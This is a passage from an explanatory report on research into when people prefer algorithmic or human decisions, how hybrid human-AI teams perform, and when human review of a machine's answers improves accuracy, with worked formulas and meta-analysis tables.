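In some of the experiments described so far, people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. In others, they wanted a human judge or doctor even though the machine was just as accurate. Researchers have pooled hundreds of such results in meta-analyses to find out when each preference appears. Other meta-analyses test whether a person and a machine decide better together than either does alone. The two questions need separate answers because people may prefer an arrangement that makes more mistakes.

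### When people prefer a machine

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It expressed each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between people's average responses to AI and to a human, divided by the typical spread of responses. A positive *d* means people favoured AI.

People favoured AI when it seemed more capable than a human and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. MIT Sloan gives forecasting stock trends as an example. In such settings *d* averaged 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.37. In all other settings people favoured humans, and *d* averaged −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). These differences are modest. If one person rates an AI and another rates a human, a *d* of 0.27 means the AI is rated higher about 58% of the time. At −0.50, the human is rated higher about 64% of the time.

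The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate averages for the four possible combinations, here without eight outlying results:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

AI that fails on one of the two considerations does about as badly as AI that fails on both. If the two simply added up, the bottom right figure would be the lowest. The participants who preferred a more accurate computer for skin cancer screening are an exception, perhaps because they had read both providers' success rates.

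Qin and colleagues found no support for another common idea, that people want machines for logical tasks and humans for emotional ones. They had 13 coders rate how logical and how emotional 93 decision contexts were, but these ratings did not predict when people favour AI if used in place of capability or personal treatment.

The studies in this analysis date from 2022 or earlier, so few participants can have talked to a modern chatbot. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) included some work from 2023 and looked for change over time. Across 440 results from 76,142 people, *d* averaged −0.21. Their published output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives an average of −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. In the later studies, people judged AI about as competent as a human (0.02), but they still felt less favourable towards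 it (−0.17) and were less inclined to use it (−0.19). Functional trust may therefore have grown faster than people's willingness to rely on a machine, although researchers may also have changed what they study.

Resistance varied with the setting:

| Setting | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| Transportation | −0.80 |
| Law and public safety | −0.45 |
| Social welfare | −0.40 |
| Investing and finance | −0.26 |
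| Healthcare | −0.19 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 |

The last two averages are not significantly different from zero. The average for transportation comes from only seven results. Among the other settings, people resisted AI most in courts and benefit offices, where they usually can't take their case elsewhere. They also resisted it more when it had extensive autonomy (−0.28) than when it had limited autonomy (−0.05). According to Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Valenzuela's business school, trust rises considerably when people can override an AI decision or opt out of it.

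The human alternative matters as well. People favoured human experts over AI (−0.27) but had no preference between AI and non-experts (0.01).

None of these averages reliably predicts the result in a single case. Zehnle and colleagues calculate that a new result could plausibly fall anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78. The two meta-analyses also found opposite effects for robots, which made people more favourable to AI in one and much less favourable in the other, though the second had only 13 results on robots.

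### People who have to act on the advice

A third meta-analysis separates bystanders, who only evaluate what an AI or a person has produced, from people who must decide whether to follow it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports that people who had to decide generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, people rated health plans from AI as highly as plans from humans, but were more likely to adopt a plan if a human had recommended it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

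This may explain some of the differences between the medical studies. The health professionals who rated the chatbot much higher than doctors for empathy were not going to follow its advice. Longoni and colleagues' participants stopped resisting medical AI when the patient was somebody else. A survey about a hypothetical stranger may therefore underestimate how strongly people will object when the decision concerns them. But distance doesn't always remove the preference for a human. People in the robot-court experiments were only reading about John's case, and they still rated the human judge as fairer.

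Researchers can also shift preferences by changing what people think about first. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study on discrimination in public-sector hiring, in which people viewed AI more favourably if they had first considered the limitations of human decision-makers. An agency that wants public support for an algorithm could probably get a more favourable survey result by first asking about biased officials.

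### Trust in a person and a machine together

In *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, Kares, König and colleagues (2023) tested whether people trust a hybrid more than either of its members. They asked 170 people to imagine managing hiring at a company and receiving a shortlist of 12 applicants from an employee, an automated system, or the two working together. Participants accepted or rejected the shortlist, then rated their trust in its source from 1 to 5. A second experiment, with 154 people, used a shortlist of employees for a bonus. The trust ratings in the table are for shortlists with equal numbers of men and women, and the rejection rates are for all shortlists.

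| | Employee | Automated system | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, job applicants | 2.92 | 2.20 | 2.93 |
| Trust, bonuses | 3.35 | 2.80 | 3.45 |
| Rejected the shortlist, job applicants | 36% | 39% | 37% |
| Rejected the shortlist, bonuses | 27% | 22% | 30% |

People trusted the employee and system together about as much as the employee alone, and clearly more than the system alone. They had no information about what the employee in the pair had done, so a person's presence alone seems to have been enough to raise trust. A shortlist of mostly men lowered trust by about half a point, regardless of who or what had produced it.

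Most of the participants were students, and they were receiving recommendations, not applying for the jobs. Patients seem harder to reassure. In the experiment by Reis and colleagues, people considered medical advice from a doctor working with AI less reliable than advice from a doctor alone.

The differences in trust also had no clear effect on what people did, since rejection rates did not differ significantly. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak link between trust and behavior when 298 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI. Scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at only .25 with how often people agreed with the AI, accounting for about 6% of the variation in agreement. A company that measures trust by questionnaire may learn very little about whether its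 staff rely on a system too much.

Kares and colleagues warn that people may scrutinise a hybrid less because they trust it. An organisation could gain much of the trust people give to human decisions by adding a person, without improving its own decisions.

### How combinations perform

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples. Combinations did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever partner was better alone, with an average of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no complementarity. The second comparison varied a great deal:

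| Experiments | Combination compared with the better partner alone |
|---|---|
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | 0.19 |
| People were better alone | 0.46 |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between that gain and the loss for decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often divides naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

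The effect of relative skill is clearest in experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which kept the design and the AI's 73% accuracy the same across different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are probably also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

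Using the better partner alone is not always a realistic option. A hospital may not know in advance whether its radiologists or its software will do better, and the law may require a person to take part. If a person has to decide anyway, it matters more how the combination compares with people alone, and the combination usually does better.

Better AI does not seem to have removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and the agents will keep adding new ones. By October 2026 they had extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that tested the AI alone, and without outliers the second figure shrinks to −0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers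 at each stage, so they may have missed errors by the agents. The pattern is still very close to the earlier one, although almost none of the studies are the same.

### When a reviewer improves a machine's decisions

A little algebra helps to explain why a person so often makes a good machine worse. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer reverses a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *r* of its right ones. Reversing a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right, so the final answer is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the machine was wrong and the reviewer reversed it:

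accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w* = *a* − *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*

Review improves accuracy only if the gain, (1 − *a*)*w*, is larger than the loss, *ar*. Dividing both by *r*(1 − *a*) gives the condition:

*w* / *r* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If a machine is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only by reversing a share of its wrong answers more than 9 times as large as the share of its right answers they reverse. A reviewer who reverses half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones has a ratio of 5, and accuracy falls to 0.90 − 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.86. If the reviewer reverses only 3% of the right answers, the ratio is nearly 17, and accuracy rises to 0.90 − 0.027 + 0.05 = 0.923.

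The condition gets much harder to meet as machines improve:

| Machine's accuracy | Ratio that review must exceed | Most right answers a reviewer can reverse while catching half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 75% | 3 | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

Even a reviewer who catches every error of a 99% accurate machine does harm by reversing more than one right answer in 99.

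The formula also accounts for the effect of relative skill. A reviewer might ignore the machine and always substitute their own answer, which is right with probability *p*. If the two make unrelated mistakes, then *w* is *p*, *r* is 1 − *p*, and the condition reduces to *p* > *a*, so this reviewer helps only if they are more accurate than the machine. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but has to override the machine only when there is a strong reason to.

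A reviewer who is cautious about reversing right answers also catches fewer errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well people tell a signal from noise, can be used to calculate this trade-off. A reviewer with a moderate ability to tell wrong answers from right ones might act on every doubt and reverse 39% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. With a 90% accurate machine, that lowers accuracy to 85%. If the same reviewer acts only on the strongest doubts, the rates might fall to 9% and 1%. Accuracy then stays at 90%, so the bank or hospital pays for a review without getting more accurate decisions.

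*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as identifying skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time, so reviewers needed a ratio of *w* to *r* above 3.3 to do better than the AI alone. In 21% of cases a person disagreed with a right answer from the AI, and rejected it about two-thirds of the time. In 13% of cases a person disagreed with a wrong answer, and rejected it 80% of the time. If people never reversed an answer they had agreed with, *w* was about .45 and *r* about .18, for a ratio of 2.5. Final accuracy would then be about 74%, about three points below the AI alone. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over very different tasks, but it suggests that people failed more often by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

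### When some errors cost more than others

So far the formula treats every mistake as equally bad. If a new error by the reviewer and a corrected error by the machine have different costs, the condition becomes:

*w* / *r* > [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × (cost of a new error / cost of a corrected error)

Suppose that a welfare agency's software is right 90% of the time, both when it accuses someone of claiming too much and when it clears someone. Suppose also that a false accusation does five times as much harm as missing a real overpayment. An official who reviews accusations then needs a ratio above only 1.8 (9 ÷ 5) to do more good than harm. The reviewer with a ratio of 5, who made decisions less accurate, meets that requirement. For every 1,000 accusations, that reviewer cancels 50 false ones but also drops 90 justified ones.

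An official who reviews the people the software cleared needs a ratio above 9 × 5, or 45. The same official should therefore cancel accusations readily but hardly ever add one. In breast screening the balance of harms is usually reversed, since most people would consider a missed cancer worse than a false alarm. A rule to override "when in doubt" doesn't account for this difference.

How to weigh the harms is a matter of judgement, and an agency under pressure to save money may weigh them differently from the people it accuses. Review also takes officials' time. If it barely improves decisions, that time may be better spent helping claimants who are waiting.

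### Asking for the person's view first

Reviewers might become more discriminating if they answer before they see the machine's answer. Two earlier experiments cited by Spillner and colleagues gave some reason for optimism. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, people who answered first accepted fewer wrong recommendations, and in the other, veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often.

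In their own experiment, Spillner and colleagues found the opposite. Each participant judged 15 students, and the AI was wrong about four of them. Having to answer first increased the odds of accepting a wrong answer from the AI by nearly 60%. Participants' final accuracy was 73%, the same as the AI's. They had no feedback and nothing at stake, which may have affected the result. In the heart-sound trial, answering first made no overall difference. The evidence is too mixed to recommend answering first as a general defence against automation bias.

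A person's first answer may be more useful if someone else settles any disagreement with the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. The arm of the EDITH trial that uses AI as the second reader works in much the same way.

In this arrangement, two people must independently reject the AI's answer to overturn it. If each person is right with probability *p*, and everyone's mistakes are unrelated, then *w* is *p*² and *r* is (1 − *p*)². The ratio *w*/*r* is therefore the square of one person's ratio. For people who are right 80% of the time, it rises from 4 to 16, which is enough to improve on a 90% accurate machine. Accuracy would be 0.90 − 0.036 + 0.064, or 92.8%.

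In practice, a case that misleads the AI often misleads people too, so their mistakes are related. Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested the method by recombining the judgements in their ten datasets. In every dataset, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who received the advice changed their minds only 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice. These averages give a ratio of about 3.4 in the override formula. That is almost exactly the ratio needed to match a 77% accurate AI, so the method roughly matched the AI alone.

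This method is still useful where the law or public opinion requires a person to approve each decision, because it prevents most of the accuracy loss that occurs when people review advice themselves. It takes more staff time, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. An organisation could save its most experienced staff for breaking ties. Less accurate people gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when a strong performer broke the ties, and lost about one point when a weak performer did. The method also fails if people have little skill to contribute. When the task was to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, people were right 51% of the time, and some forms of explained advice gave better results than this method.

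### Explanations and feedback

Many designers hope that explanations will help people recognise a machine's bad advice, but three of the four analyses here found no clear benefit from them. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Spillner and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how often people accepted wrong answers. In the skin cancer data that Berger, Analytis and colleagues used, dermatologists did no better when the advice was explained. In the 2026 *AutoAnalysis* data, people gained more from generative AI when it explained itself, but this result compares experiments that also differed in other ways.

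Explanations of an AI's answers may help only people who can find out whether those answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reply to the 2024 meta-analysis. They reread all 74 of its papers and found that the typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers as they went along. Most participants therefore had no way to discover when the AI was reliable, which helps explain why they could not tell.

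Berger, Burton and colleagues then compared the results with and without such feedback. A positive *g* again means the combination outperformed the better partner alone.

| | Average *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

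Feedback made the most difference when the AI also gave explanations. A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations go with wrong answers. For example, a loan officer might notice that the program is usually wrong when its main reason for refusing someone is a recent change of address.

The reply weakens the pessimistic conclusion but doesn't overturn it. Both intervals for feedback include zero, so the data don't establish that people with feedback achieve complementarity. The result for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effects. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues call for trials that test the effect of feedback directly.

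Feedback can also make people less useful as reviewers. *The Confidence Equation*, by Lee, Cho and colleagues in the Journal of Management Studies, reports six studies of corporate credit ratings. Over three sessions, participants saw how accurate they and the AI had been. Their accuracy rose and they relied on the AI more, although they still stayed too close to their own first estimates. Those first estimates also moved towards the AI's. That is good for a person who works alone, but an analyst whose judgement has become more like the AI's will probably make more of the same mistakes and catch fewer of them.

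Many workplaces cannot provide complete feedback. Loan officers, for example, can learn when the program is too generous much more easily than when it is too harsh, because they see repayment outcomes only for approved loans (the selective-labels problem).

### Sending people only selected cases

Giving reviewers the cases on which the machine is less reliable also helps to meet the condition, because it lowers the ratio they need. Suppose a bank's program is right about 95% of all applications but only 60% of the tenth it marks as uncertain, which means it is right about nearly 99% of the rest. The reviewer from the earlier example, who reverses half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, has a ratio of 5. That is well above the 1.5 needed for the uncertain applications, but far short of the roughly 89 needed for the others.

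If this person reviews every application, accuracy falls from 95% to 88%. If the same person reviews only the uncertain tenth, accuracy on those applications rises from 60% to 74%, which raises overall accuracy to 96.4%.

The example assumes that the reviewer does as well on uncertain cases as on ordinary ones. The reviewer may do worse, because an application can be hard for the program when the file contains too little information, which makes it hard for a person too. Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer is most worthwhile when the reviewer can get more information, for instance by telephoning the applicant.

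The program's confidence also has to be lower in cases where it is more likely to be wrong. A confident mistake, such as a debt calculated from the wrong person's records, would never reach the reviewer. To measure how often this happens, the bank could also send a small random sample of confident decisions for review. It would need to treat the sample mainly as a test of the program and require firm evidence before reversing any decision, since a reviewer who overrides freely would introduce more errors than they corrected.

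There is little direct evidence on dividing the work. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average result was positive (0.22) but far from significant. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments with some division of labour had better results compared with both people alone and the better partner, but the kinds of task that are easy to divide may explain the difference. MASAI, which sent only the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists, is stronger evidence that sorting can save work safely, although a radiologist still looked at every image.
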